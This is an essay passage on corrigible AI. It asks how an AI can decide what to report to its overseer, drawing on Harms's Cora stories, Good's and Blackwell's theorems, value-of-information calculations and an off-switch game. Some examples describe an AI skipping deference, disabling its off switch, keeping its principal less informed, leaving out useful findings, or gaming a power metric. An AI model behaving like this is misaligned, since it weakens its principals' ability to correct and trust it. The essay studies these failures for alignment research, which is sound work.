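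Threats to Prince's life bear on correction because he can't correct Cora if he is dead. This is her main reason for removing the nail. When armed men come to the door looking for him, she misleads them without quite lying and then goes straight to him to report it. Threats to communication also bear on correction, and Cora learns English so that he can correct her in words. An AI could know nothing about what its principal wants to do with his life and still work out that he has to be alive, conscious and able to reach it in order to correct it.

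Cora reasons that a permanent injury to one of the guests would disempower Prince because nobody could reverse it. But burning firewood is also irreversible, and she wouldn't report that to him. She can single out the injury only by assuming that he would want to undo it.

She makes a similar assumption about the toxic by-product. Prince ordered her to build a computer-chip factory, and she suspects that if she tells him about the substance building up there, he will order her to ignore it and carry on. She tells him anyway, so she can't be choosing her reports by what she thinks he cares about. But a factory has many by-products, including warm air, and she picks out the one that could kill people or damage the environment. She seems to be using a general model of human concerns, which is the other reply a defender of CAST could give.

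The evidence against Prince's religion fits the standard surprisingly well. Cora thinks he may need the information to correct her, but she worries that it could depress him and make him less able to do so. She asks him in the abstract how she should handle information like this, and he tells her to consult a friend he trusts. If he had asked her to just tell him, she would have. Her aim is to keep him able to correct her. Still, she can foresee his distress only because she knows something about his values, namely how much his faith matters to him.

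### What Cora leaves out

Prince finds out about the ulcer treatment while reading Cora's journal and asks why she didn't mention it. She explains that she was looking for ways to make money and couldn't see how to profit from it. When he asks about its humanitarian value, she says she doesn't care about that. Harms lists this among the downsides of corrigibility. Cora applied the standard correctly, so the downside comes from the standard itself.

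This story is hard to reconcile with the one about dying strangers. There, Cora raises the deaths with Prince because he surely cares about many of the people and letting them die might be a mistake. She could have reasoned the same way about ulcers. People are suffering from an illness that she knows how to treat, Prince cares about some of them, and her silence might be a mistake. Yet she seems to treat her inaction as something he might want to correct in the story about strangers but not in the one about ulcers.

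If inaction counts, nearly every fact that Cora could act on becomes relevant to correction. Harms writes in his open questions about corrigibility that nearly everything an AI could affect might count as a consequence of its actions, since the AI could have behaved differently and changed it. He asks whether giving the principal power to correct the AI's actions then amounts to giving the principal power in general. An AI can't use a standard that wide to choose five messages from a million readings, so it would need another way to rank them. In the story about strangers, Cora ranks them by what Prince cares about.

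In another story, Cora discovers a drug that causes euphoria and, over several months, infertility. She expects Prince to sell it and later deny knowing about the side effect, but she tells him about the drug and its dangers because she wants to empower him and leave the responsibility with him. Knowing how to treat ulcers would also empower him. If Cora used a wider standard and reported whatever increased his power to do anything, she would mention both drugs and every other useful fact she came across, and she would need some way to decide which powers were worth his attention.

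The standard only partly explains Cora's silence about Prince's fitness. He gradually stops exercising and spending time outdoors as he relies on her for manual labour. A sick principal is worse at correcting his AI, and in another story Cora suggests for this reason that he stop getting drunk on Friday nights. She misses his loss of fitness because Harms wants a corrigible agent to focus on the immediate situation and avoid long-term modelling where it can. An AI that looked further ahead could have warned Prince about his health without departing from the standard. But it would have had no reason to mention that he was becoming unhappy, as long as he stayed alert and able to give orders.

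Cora also doesn't volunteer opinions about taste. When Prince tells her to make the house look nice, she asks him what he means, because she doesn't trust herself to guess. If he had never brought it up, she would have had no reason to tell him that his new curtains looked dreadful. In another story, she goes out to buy bread and overhears that he is gluten-intolerant. She buys ordinary bread anyway, since the shop accepts returns and satisfying his preferences isn't really her job. Most people could accept a servant who offers no opinion about curtains. Not hearing about a treatment for ulcers is much worse, but if Cora reports only what bears on correction, she has no reason to treat the two omissions differently.

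### What counts as a mistake

An AI that reports its own flaws and mistakes needs a standard for identifying them. When Harms tried to sharpen his account of corrigibility, he defined a flaw as a feature of the world that an agent judges, by its own values, to be worse than some alternative. For example, the mess on Bob's carpet is a flaw to Bob because he prefers a clean carpet. Because Prince does the correcting, Cora's flaws on this definition are whatever is worse by Prince's values.

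Cora can find some mistakes without knowing what her principal values. If the plant's AI predicts 80 degrees and the thermometer reads 95, the prediction was wrong regardless of anyone's values. If Cora tries to draw a cat and the result looks like a dog, she has failed at her task. A defender of CAST could say that only errors like these are relevant to correction, where the AI believes something false or fails to do what it was trying to do. Cora could then decide what to report without knowing her principal's values, but she would have no reason to report the toxic by-product if the factory was running exactly as she had designed it.

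In one of Harms's stories, Cora makes a mistake that she couldn't have found this way. While tidying the house, she throws away a crumpled piece of paper from Prince's desk. An hour later he comes to her with the paper, looking angry, and asks whether she threw his notes away. She says yes, and offers to explain her reasoning in case that helps him correct it. Her honesty couldn't help him during that hour, because crumpled paper is usually rubbish and she didn't yet know that she had made a mistake. He gets his notes back because she prefers reversible actions and had put the paper in the bin instead of burning it.

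Cora looks for mistakes that Prince hasn't noticed. In her free time she reads over her journal and imagines what he would think of her thoughts and actions. If she finds something she believes he would correct, she can bring it to him. To a critic of CAST, this sounds a lot like asking whether he would care.

The defender can answer that predicting a correction means predicting behaviour. Cora only has to predict that Prince will object, which doesn't require a theory of what he values, let alone sharing his values. Similarly, a footballer can learn when a particular referee will blow the whistle without knowing what the referee thinks the rules are for. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that correction-relevance requires value alignment.

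It is a worse answer to the charge that Cora needs value learning, because using evidence about someone to predict what they will object to is a way of learning what they care about. The footballer can get by on the referee's record because most fouls resemble earlier fouls. Prince's record lacks the cases Cora needs, since he has never corrected her over anything he didn't know about. If she had kept quiet about ten medical discoveries, he would have complained about none of them, and she might conclude that he didn't mind.

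Predicted corrections also can't explain why Cora reports the toxic by-product. She expects Prince to tell her to ignore it, so if she reported only what she thought he would correct, she would say nothing. Harms has her set aside her model of the situation and tell him anyway. This is wise, because her prediction could be wrong and people could die. But she can't set aside her model for every observation, or she would report all of them. She needs a way to recognise which matters are too serious to leave to her guess about what Prince will say.

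### What counts as irreversible

Irreversibility looks like a more neutral standard than error, but preventing one irreversible loss can cause another. Cora puts out the candle because Prince can relight it if she is wrong, whereas burnt wax can't be recovered. But Prince may lose an evening of candlelight, which he can't get back either. Harms recognizes this problem, which is why Cora tells Prince about the candle in case he has a time-sensitive reason for wanting it lit. Harms also concedes that physics makes every situation irreversible to some extent, and says an AI's caution should depend on the stakes.

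The same difficulty arises in environmental law, where some versions of the precautionary principle give special weight to irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends largely on how you describe it. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't then use the land for something else in May. Even a plainly permanent change, such as losing a wisdom tooth, may not call for a special policy. Sunstein argues that a permanent change justifies special precautions only if it is for the worse and reasonably large.

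A more technical definition of irreversibility doesn't remove the problem. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considers whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is the natural choice for an AI designed to avoid value judgments. But a candle burning down and a house burning down are both irreversible in that sense, so the AI can't use it to decide which one to report.

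A more promising idea from economics is to preserve things because we may later learn that we want them. Sunstein describes an argument by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to open a redwood forest to loggers. If you don't yet know what the forest is worth but expect to find out, cutting it down now means you can't use what you learn, so it is worth giving something up to wait. This suits Cora, because she doesn't have to know what Prince wants as long as he can decide later. But how much it is worth giving up depends on how large and how likely the losses are, and there are often irreversible losses on both sides. Sunstein notes that efforts to limit climate change may increase reliance on nuclear energy, which could also cause irreversible harms. An AI that can send only five messages has a similar problem, since a warning about one permanent loss may take the place of a warning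 about another.

AI researchers ran into the problem when they tried to stop machines from causing side effects. One simple approach penalises an AI for making it impossible to return to some earlier or undisturbed situation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) objects that this ignores the size of the damage. Once the AI has broken one vase, it can't return, so breaking a hundred more makes no difference to the penalty. An AI also shouldn't try to prevent every irreversible event, since a person eating food is one. The paper's own measure compares the situations still reachable with those that would have been reachable from a chosen baseline, so larger disruptions receive larger penalties. But the size of a disruption then depends on which situations the AI's model treats as different. If the model recorded the position of every grain of sand, raking a garden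 path would count as an enormous disruption.

Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure of impact probably can't be useful if it ignores human values. She credited the point to Rohin Shah. The host, Daniel Filan, had imagined someone altering the climate so that a hurricane struck an important city, and asked how this would differ from other changes, apart from people caring about it more.

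A measure that ignores human values is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. Suppose an AI can score at most 1 point for its task and loses 2 points if it does anything. It will do nothing, which is safe but useless. Similarly, a reporting filter could ignore human values by passing along every irreversible change. Some researchers reply that an impact measure can depend partly on human values, as long as it needs less information about people than an AI would need to learn all their values. Correction-relevance probably meets this weaker requirement.

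Some of the information is easy to find. Somebody has lit the candle, so Cora thinks Prince may want it to burn. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) turns this kind of inference into an algorithm and tests it on simulated robots. In one test, Alice has a battery-powered toy train. A robot that follows only its stated instructions lets the train run out of power. Two other robots penalise changes to the room or actions that make some of its states impossible to reach. They treat putting in a fresh battery as a side effect, so they don't solve the problem either. The robot with the new algorithm detects that one battery has gone and the train is working, infers that Alice wants it to work, and brings it another battery.

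The algorithm fails in a different room, where a vase stands far from any path Alice would have taken. The intact vase is no evidence that she cares about it, because she would never have come close enough to knock it over. The algorithm therefore can't identify breaking the vase as a side effect, although both robots that penalise changes avoid breaking it. An AI that tries to keep things reversible can protect something without evidence that anyone wants it, but it needs evidence about people to recognise the losses they are happy to accept, such as a used battery.

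### Instructions and the journal

A defender of CAST can admit that Cora needs help deciding which losses and mistakes matter, and say that Prince can provide it. In one story, he complains that she keeps bothering him with trivial things like the candle and the nail. She worries that he will lose some of his power over her if she just goes quiet, so she asks for a few minutes to find out how quiet he wants her to be. He is busy, so she leaves him alone for half an hour. Then they work out together when she should come to him immediately, wait for a natural opportunity, or just write something down. They also set a time to check whether she has overcorrected.

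This arrangement is sensible and doesn't require Cora to adopt any of Prince's goals. But the thresholds contain information about his concerns, which reporting only what bears on correction was meant to make unnecessary. By Cora's own standard, the nail was a threat to his life and the candle was a waste of wax, yet he puts both in the same category. His instructions can also depend on values. After he reads about the ulcer treatment, he tells her to make an exception for matters of large humanitarian interest. To follow this instruction, she has to judge what counts as humanitarian and what counts as large, which is the same kind of judgement as recognising an important side effect.

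Prince could give that instruction only because he had seen an example of what he was missing. Cora's journal can supply such examples. She writes down even thoughts that seem irrelevant, in case they reveal a flaw in her mind, and she keeps the journal in plain English, organised so that he can search and filter it. The journal is more useful than a log of the plant's million readings because it includes her reasoning. When Prince finds an omission, he can see why she made it and correct the rule behind it.

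But he learned of the ulcer treatment only because he happened to read the right entry. Suppose Cora writes 1,000 entries a day and he reads 20 at random, so he has a 2% chance of seeing any particular entry. If she keeps leaving out the same sort of thing, he will probably notice. Once she has failed to mention 100 useful treatments, there is about an 87% chance that he has read about at least one of them, and he can then give her an instruction that covers the rest. But he still has only a 2% chance of seeing an unusual omission that she makes once. As with the plant's log, searching would help only if he already suspected what he might find.

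Reading the journal also takes time. The ulcer treatment could still help people when Prince eventually found it. But if Cora had instead recorded a gas leak in a stranger's house across town, which threatened neither Prince nor his power to correct her, he would probably have read about it too late.

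## Mathematical results on ranking information without knowing the listener's goals

Prince misses things in Cora's journal because reading takes time. If reading took no time, she could write everything and he could read it all, so she would never have to judge what mattered to him. Statisticians and economists have proved a version of this, and have also studied what happens when the listener can receive only some of the information.

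### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes the puzzle. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You can calculate its chance of winning using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or using everything you know. Both calculations may be correct, so it isn't obvious why you should base your bet on the one that uses more evidence. Good's answer was that you should expect to do at least as well with that one, and often better.

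Suppose the manager of the chemical plant thinks there is a 10% chance that the relief valve has stuck. Replacing it costs $20,000, and leaving a stuck valve in place costs $300,000. If she has to decide now, leaving the valve has an expected cost of $30,000, so she replaces it for $20,000. If the AI can first tell her for certain whether the valve is stuck, she replaces it only if it is, at an expected cost of $2,000. The report is worth $18,000 to her. A manager who would lose only $10,000 from a stuck valve would leave it alone either way, so the report would be worth nothing to him, but it wouldn't make him worse off.

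The general proof is short. Suppose the manager can choose between several acts, and the AI's report can come out in several ways. Write g(j, k) for the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the AI sends report k:

g(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) P(eₖ | Kᵢ) U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ)

Here P(Kᵢ) is the probability that the world is in state Kᵢ, P(eₖ | Kᵢ) is the probability of report k in that state, and U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ) is the utility of act j in that state. If she decides without the report, she must pick one act for all possible reports and gets maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k). If she waits for the report, she can pick the best act for each one and gets Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k). The second quantity is never smaller, because she could still pick the same act after every report.

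The proof works for any U, so the AI doesn't need to know what the manager cares about. If she had unlimited attention, the AI could report everything it observed, and the argument that it must know something about her values to filter its reports would fail at its first step.

Good also considered evidence that a person already has. According to Torsell, he treated it as a record and argued that the person should keep consulting it as long as doing so has almost no drawbacks. The plant's log is such a record, but at one second per reading, the manager would need more than eleven days without sleep to read a single day's entries. Another drawback is that people who get too many warnings may start to ignore them.

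Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* makes the theorem's other conditions explicit. One is that finding out must not change the thing you want to know about. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to make sure it is dry, since the test uses up the match. The listener must also expect to revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the act that looks best. Reports can also affect people in ways the theorem leaves out, as with the patient who despairs at an accurate prognosis and kills himself. These conditions matter for an AI that talks to real people, but the attention limit would be a problem even if the plant's manager were perfectly rational.

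### Noisier versions of the same report

An AI that can't report everything has to compare the reports it could make. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such comparisons are possible without knowing the listener's goals.

Suppose two detectors can warn a manager about a gas leak. The better one sounds in 90% of leaks and in 10% of cases without a leak. The other is the same model with a loose wire that reverses its output one time in five, so it sounds in 74% of leaks and 26% of cases without one. Whether the manager worries about her workers, her neighbours or the price of gas, she should be at least as happy with the better detector, because she could imitate the other one by reversing the better detector's output one time in five.

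Blackwell's theorem generalises this example. Call a source of reports a signal, and write σ(d | s) for the probability that it produces report d when the world is in state s. A signal σ′ is a noisier version of σ, or a *garbling* of it, if

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ_d κ(d, d′) σ(d | s)

for some κ, where κ(d, d′) is the probability of turning report d into report d′. For each d these probabilities add up to 1. They don't depend on s, so whoever adds the noise doesn't have to know the true state of the world. In the example, κ is 0.8 for keeping the output and 0.2 for reversing it. The theorem is that σ is at least as useful as σ′ to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, exactly when σ′ is a garbling of σ.

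In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original, but he could prove the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended work by Sherman and Stein to give a more general proof.

The theorem lets an AI make some choices without any information about values. It can report a temperature to the nearest degree instead of the nearest ten degrees, or use a working sensor instead of a faulty one, if the better report takes no longer to read. It can also tell the manager which valve has stuck instead of just that one has.

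Most of the plant's choices aren't like this. Suppose the AI can tell the manager either whether the relief valve has stuck or whether the pump is failing. Adding noise to the valve report can't turn it into the pump report, because the valve report is the same whether or not the pump is failing. The reverse is also true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that whenever one signal is not a garbling of another, somebody facing some decision would do strictly better with the first. Here, a manager deciding whether to replace the valve wants the valve report, and one deciding whether to replace the pump wants the pump report.

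*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Blackwell's ranking as a partial order, in which many pairs of signals are unranked. Reports on different subjects usually can't be ranked against each other this way, so the AI needs to know something about the recipient to choose between them.

### What a report is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, published a way to put a price on information in 1966, in a paper called *Information Value Theory*. Howard and Matheson (1984) later reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it. In the notation of Good's proof, that is

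Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) − maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The valve report's value of $18,000 was calculated this way. Good proved that the difference is never negative, and Howard was interested in its size. Both terms contain U, so the AI can't calculate the difference without knowing something about the listener's utilities. It also needs to know which acts she can take, since a report about a pump that she can't repair or replace may be worth nothing.

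Howard contrasted his measure with Claude Shannon's information theory, in which the amount of information, measured in bits, depends only on probabilities. He gave the example of losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper. If the two events are equally likely, learning of either gives you the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, but most people would much rather hear about the stock market loss in time to do something.

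His main example was a company bidding for a contract, which it gets if its bid is the lowest. It doesn't know its own cost of doing the work, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, or its competitors' lowest bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, and it expects to earn 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise that by 1/96. Learning the competitors' lowest bid would raise it by 27/96, so that fact is worth 27 times as much even though its range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The company can use the competitors' bid to win every contract it expects to be profitable, whereas knowing its cost mainly helps it adjust its own bid slightly.

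Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The value of one message may therefore depend on what the others contain, so an AI can't always find the best five messages by scoring each observation separately and sending the top five.

### Three faults and one report

Suppose a family owns the chemical plant, and the AI suspects it has caused a solvent leak, let a project run over budget, and overwritten the family's archive of old letters and photographs. It has time to investigate and report only one, and the family can repair a fault only if the AI reports it. All three would be the AI's own mistakes, so correction-relevance doesn't determine which one to choose.

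The owner might be Ines or Karl. They would lose the same amount from a leak or an overrun, but Karl cares far more about the archive. The table gives the losses in thousands of dollars, including what each would pay to avoid losing the letters and photographs. If repairs are free and complete, the expected gain from investigating a fault is its probability times the loss.

| Possible fault | Probability | Loss to Ines | Loss to Karl | Expected gain for Ines | Expected gain for Karl | Information in bits |
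|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent leak | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Cost overrun | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Overwritten family archive | 0.9 | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.47 |

The AI should investigate the leak for Ines and the archive for Karl. The facts about the plant, the budget and the archive are the same in both cases, and only the owner's concerns differ.

The last column shows how much information, in Shannon's sense, the AI would expect to get by checking each fault. This is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of the fault, and it is highest when p is one half. A filter that maximised information in bits would therefore investigate the cost overrun, which is not the best choice for either owner and would lower the expected gain by 5 for Ines and 75 for Karl. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) likewise notes that Blackwell's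 ranking depends on more than the amount of information.

Other filters that ignore values do no better overall. Any rule that uses only the probabilities will choose the same fault for both owners, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Investigating the most likely fault, the archive, is right for Karl but the worst possible choice for Ines. Investigating the least likely fault, the leak, is right for Ines but wrong for Karl.

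### Predictions that serve many goals

Some computer scientists have tried to build predictors that work for people with different goals. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training a single predictor that people can later use with many different loss functions, without going back to the data. A loss function is a rule for how bad an action was, given the outcome.

To see why this might be possible, suppose the AI tells the plant's manager that there is a 10% chance the valve has stuck. Replacing it still costs $20,000, so she should replace it if a stuck valve would cost her more than $200,000. A manager who would lose $300,000 should replace it and one who would lose $100,000 shouldn't, but the AI can give both the same report without knowing how much either would lose.

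This always works if the AI's probabilities are the true ones. In practice, a trained predictor rarely learns the true probabilities, so the 2021 paper sets a more modest standard. It considers a family of loss functions and a comparison class of simpler rules for choosing actions. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the family, there is an adjustment k such that following k(f(x)) does almost as well on ℓ as the best rule in the comparison class. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the original work showed that computers can learn such predictors efficiently for all convex loss functions, a large family that includes squared error.

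The adjustment depends on the loss function but requires no further learning. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives two examples for an event that either happens or doesn't. For squared error, you keep the predicted probability. For absolute error, you act as though the event will happen if its probability is above one half, and as though it won't otherwise. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) also describes this step as specific to the loss but typically simple.

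This supports CAST because an AI often doesn't need to know the principal's values to decide what to tell her about the valve. It can give her a probability and let her weigh the consequences and decide for herself, as a corrigible AI should.

An omnipredictor doesn't help the AI decide whether to mention the valve at all, because it predicts an outcome that somebody has already chosen, such as whether the valve will fail. The AI could train one for every variable in the plant, but the manager would have a million predictions to read and only enough time for five messages. In the example of Ines and Karl, the AI had the correct probability of every fault, but it couldn't tell which one to investigate until it knew who the owner was.

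### Reporting to someone with an off switch

So far the AI has only had to inform its principal. A corrigible AI also has to let her stop it, and a limit on what it can tell her may affect whether it lets her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simple mathematical model.

In the game, a human and an AI each see part of the situation. The AI can act immediately, which in the model includes disabling its off switch. It can also turn itself off, or wait for the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff, so the AI's goal is to maximize the human's payoff. In an earlier version from 2017, the human knew everything the AI knew, and an AI unsure what a rational human wanted did best by always waiting for her decision.

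Waiting is no longer always best when the AI has private information. In one example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running the 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and has a payoff of -5, while running the 1.0 code on version 2.0 has a payoff of -1.

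If the AI always waits, the person does best by approving the code only when she has version 2.0, and their expected payoff is 1. Their expected payoff rises to 7/4 if the AI runs the 1.0 code without asking, since little can go wrong, and waits only when it has written the 2.0 code. She can then infer from the AI's decision to wait which code it has written, even though it hasn't sent a message.

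Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers to her. They also prove that more communication never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve. However, if the AI can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less.

Suppose, for example, that the plant's AI can start an overnight production run. The AI detects whether the tank holds solvent A, B or C, and the manager knows whether tonight's order is from a northern customer, is from a southern customer, or has been cancelled. The nine combinations are equally likely, and not starting the run is worth 0.

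| | Solvent A | Solvent B | Solvent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cancelled | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Northern customer | −2 | +10 | +10 |
| Southern customer | +10 | −2 | +10 |

Solvent C is cheap and suits both customers, so it carries little risk. If the AI can't send any information about the solvent, it does best by always waiting. The manager then approves the run unless the order has been cancelled, and the expected payoff is 36/9, or 4.

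Now suppose the AI can send one of two messages when it waits. The best plan is to name the solvent when it is A or B, and to start the run without asking when it is C. This raises the expected payoff to 39/9. If the AI always waited, it would have to use the same message for C and one of the other solvents, and it could get at most 38/9. It stops asking about C because its two messages are more useful for telling A and B apart. With a third message, it could name every solvent, so it would go back to always waiting, for an expected payoff of 40/9.

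This is a problem for an AI that shares its principal's payoffs, but a purely corrigible AI doesn't share them, so it could keep asking about all three solvents and accept 38/9 instead of 39/9. But it would still need to know something about the payoffs to use its messages well. If it used one message for C and the other for both A and B, the manager would do no better than if it had told her nothing about the solvent. An AI can therefore be completely willing to defer and still not know which distinctions its principal needs to hear about.

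The game also shows that Good's theorem can fail when a second decision-maker is involved. Garber and colleagues consider a person who decides using only her own information and ignores what she could learn from the AI's choice to wait. Giving her more information can lower the payoff. For instance, she may learn that a plan is slightly bad on average and start rejecting it, even though the AI was already turning itself off whenever the plan would do harm. An AI that shared her payoffs could then have an incentive to keep her less informed. This is a reason to want an AI to aim to keep its principal informed, as CAST requires, and not only to get her good results.

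These results show what can happen in a simplified model. The game lasts one round, asking the human carries no penalty, and the main results assume that she is rational. The paper leaves open whether examples like these are common in the real world.

### How much the AI would have to know

The reporting problem may be easier in practice than Blackwell's theorem suggests. The theorem ranks one report above another only if every conceivable decision-maker would agree, including one who wants the plant to explode. Real plant managers have much more similar goals, so a general model of human concerns could settle many of the comparisons that the theorem leaves open.

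When the AI does need to know something about its own principal, a very rough estimate can be enough. Investigating the archive is better than investigating the leak if 0.9 times the loss is more than 20, so the loss must be more than about 22. The AI doesn't need to know that the archive is worth 5 to Ines and 100 to Karl. It could overestimate her loss fourfold, or underestimate his fourfold, and still choose correctly. It could probably learn enough by asking the owner one question, and might learn enough from a remark by Karl about his grandmother's letters. If the AI couldn't find out, it could average over the owners it might have, but its choice would then depend on how likely it thought each one was.

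The AI may still need a lot of information in total, because a plant may have thousands of possible faults and the AI would need at least a rough idea of how much each one matters. Asking about all of them would use up the attention that the filter was supposed to save, and the AI can only ask about the archive if it realizes that somebody might care about it. The mathematics doesn't determine how many faults are like the leak, which Ines and Karl weigh equally, and how many are like the archive.

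## Formal measures that average over many possible goals

An AI that doesn't know whether it works for Ines or Karl can still investigate the fault with the highest average gain. Suppose nine in ten owners are like Ines and one in ten is like Karl. In thousands of dollars, the average gain from investigating the archive is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 90, or 13.05. Investigating the leak is worth 20 to both kinds of owner, and investigating the cost overrun is worth 15, so the AI investigates the leak.

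This is right for owners like Ines, but each owner like Karl loses 70, because he gains 20 instead of the 90 he would have gained from the archive. The average loss across all owners is 7. An AI that first asked which kind of owner it had would achieve an average gain of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90, or 27, instead of 20, so asking is worthwhile if the owner's time and trouble are worth less than $7,000.

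When more than about 18% of owners are like Karl, the archive has the highest average gain, but each owner like Ines loses out by 15.5.

Researchers can weight the possible owners or goals in two ways. The first is to average over all conceivable goals, using weights fixed in advance without studying anyone. If this worked, a reporting filter would need no information about values. The second is to average over the goals that humans tend to have. The AI then wouldn't have to study its own principal, but someone would still have to study people.

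### All conceivable goals

If the AI averages over every conceivable owner of the plant, for each owner who would lose 1,000 from a leak and 5 from the archive, there is another who would lose 5 from a leak and 1,000 from the archive. If the AI gives both the same weight, every fault has the same average loss, L.

| Possible fault | Gain for Ines | Gain for Karl | Average if 90% are like Ines | Average over all conceivable owners |
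|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent leak | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.02 L |
| Cost overrun | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.5 L |
| Overwritten family archive | 4.5 | 90 | 13.05 | 0.9 L |

The AI would investigate the archive because it is the most likely fault. Averaging over all conceivable owners means that only the probabilities affect the AI's choice, and that choice is the worst possible one for nine owners out of ten.

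The same thing happens in Arbital's cancer example, where the AI has to decide whether to mention a change in thyroid-stimulating hormone or in serotonin. Take any utility function u and swap the roles of the two substances to get a mirror image, u*. Hearing about serotonin is worth as much to someone with u as hearing about the thyroid hormone is to someone with u*. If Q(u) is the weight on u, and u and u* have equal weights, then

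Σ Q(u) V(serotonin, u) = Σ Q(u) V(thyroid, u)

where V is the value of a report to someone with that utility function. Both sums contain the same terms in a different order. An average over all conceivable goals therefore can't tell the two reports apart, as long as the changes are equally likely and the patient can do as much about one as the other.

In a real patient the two aren't perfectly interchangeable. A large change in serotonin might leave her too depressed to pursue any goal, which an AI could recognise as bad for nearly every goal she might have. But if the change made her unhappy without making her less capable, the AI would have no reason to mention it. Cora likewise has no reason to mention a change that makes Prince unhappy but leaves him able to give orders.

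An average over human goals easily separates the two substances, because nearly everyone wants to avoid misery and hardly anyone has a view about thyroid-stimulating hormone. But the weights in this average are a general model of human concerns, written as a probability distribution, so they already contain information about human values.

### Harms's measure of power

Harms's 2024 formal measure of corrigibility mostly takes the first approach. Its main component is the principal's power to shape some part of the world (the "domain") through their own actions.

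In his example, Alice is a queen and the domain is her diet. On a scale from −100 to 100, she gives broccoli −50, cake 10 and pizza 80. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants are clumsy, so they bring what she ordered only 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, for an average score of 44.5.

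Some of that score doesn't depend on her orders, since she would sometimes get pizza by luck. Harms therefore subtracts the score she would average if her order came from a randomly drawn set of values. Each food is equally likely to be the favourite under random values, so she would average (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. This leaves her with a power of about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her average score would rise to 70 and her power to about 57.

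Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language. Alice eats pizza at every meal, but her power falls to 0. To see why, write v for her values, x for her surroundings, a for her order and d for the meal she gets. Her power in this one situation is

E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

In the first term, the queen's order a follows her own values v, but any other sign of her values that the servants can detect, such as her body language, follows a random set v′. The servants respond to a and v′ by serving d. In the second term, her order also follows v′, and the servants serve d′. Both terms score the meal by v. Servants who ignore her orders respond only to v′, so they serve the same meals in both terms and the difference is zero. Harms wanted this result because a queen whose orders have no effect can't correct her servants, even if they feed her well.

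To measure power in general, he averages this difference over v as well. He draws both v and v′ from a fixed distribution, Q, which gives more weight to simpler values and doesn't depend on what the AI believes about Alice. If Q were the AI's own estimate of her values, the AI could change her measured power by changing what she was likely to want. Her measured power would be zero if the AI became certain of her values, because v′ would always equal v, so the AI could often raise it by making her values more random. Fixing Q in advance removes this incentive.

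Letting the AI remain ignorant of people was therefore not Harms's reason for choosing Q. His penalty for changing the principal's values still uses the AI's actual beliefs about those values.

The measure has no term for warnings, but it could still give the AI some reason to inform Alice. If a cook had swapped two lines on the menu, so that ordering pizza brought broccoli, telling Alice would let her get the food she wants again and so increase her power. But the AI knows to look in the kitchen only because Harms chose diet as the domain. The manager of a chemical plant needs to hear about many domains, and whoever lists them has already judged what matters to her.

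If the designers instead used one enormous domain that included everything at the plant, what was worth reporting would depend on Q. Giving simple values more weight doesn't help, because Q would then give more weight to having as many pigeons on the roof as possible than to keeping the staff safe, fairly paid and not too bored, which is a more complicated goal.

### Why Harms discarded the formula

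In 2025 Harms retracted the formula because of its second term, which is subtracted from the first. An AI can raise the score by shrinking the second term, which means producing outcomes that are bad by most people's values. Harms had assumed that the AI couldn't do this without also shrinking the first term. He later noticed that the AI can tell the two terms apart, because the person's order always matches their values in the second term but usually doesn't in the first.

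A modified version of Alice's kitchen can illustrate the problem. Suppose that Alice always orders her favourite food, and that the servants can detect her values and can also serve ashes, which everybody scores at −100. If the scores for the three foods are random, a person's favourite food scores about 50 on average, and somebody else's favourite about 0. Servants who always bring what Alice orders therefore give her a power of about 50.

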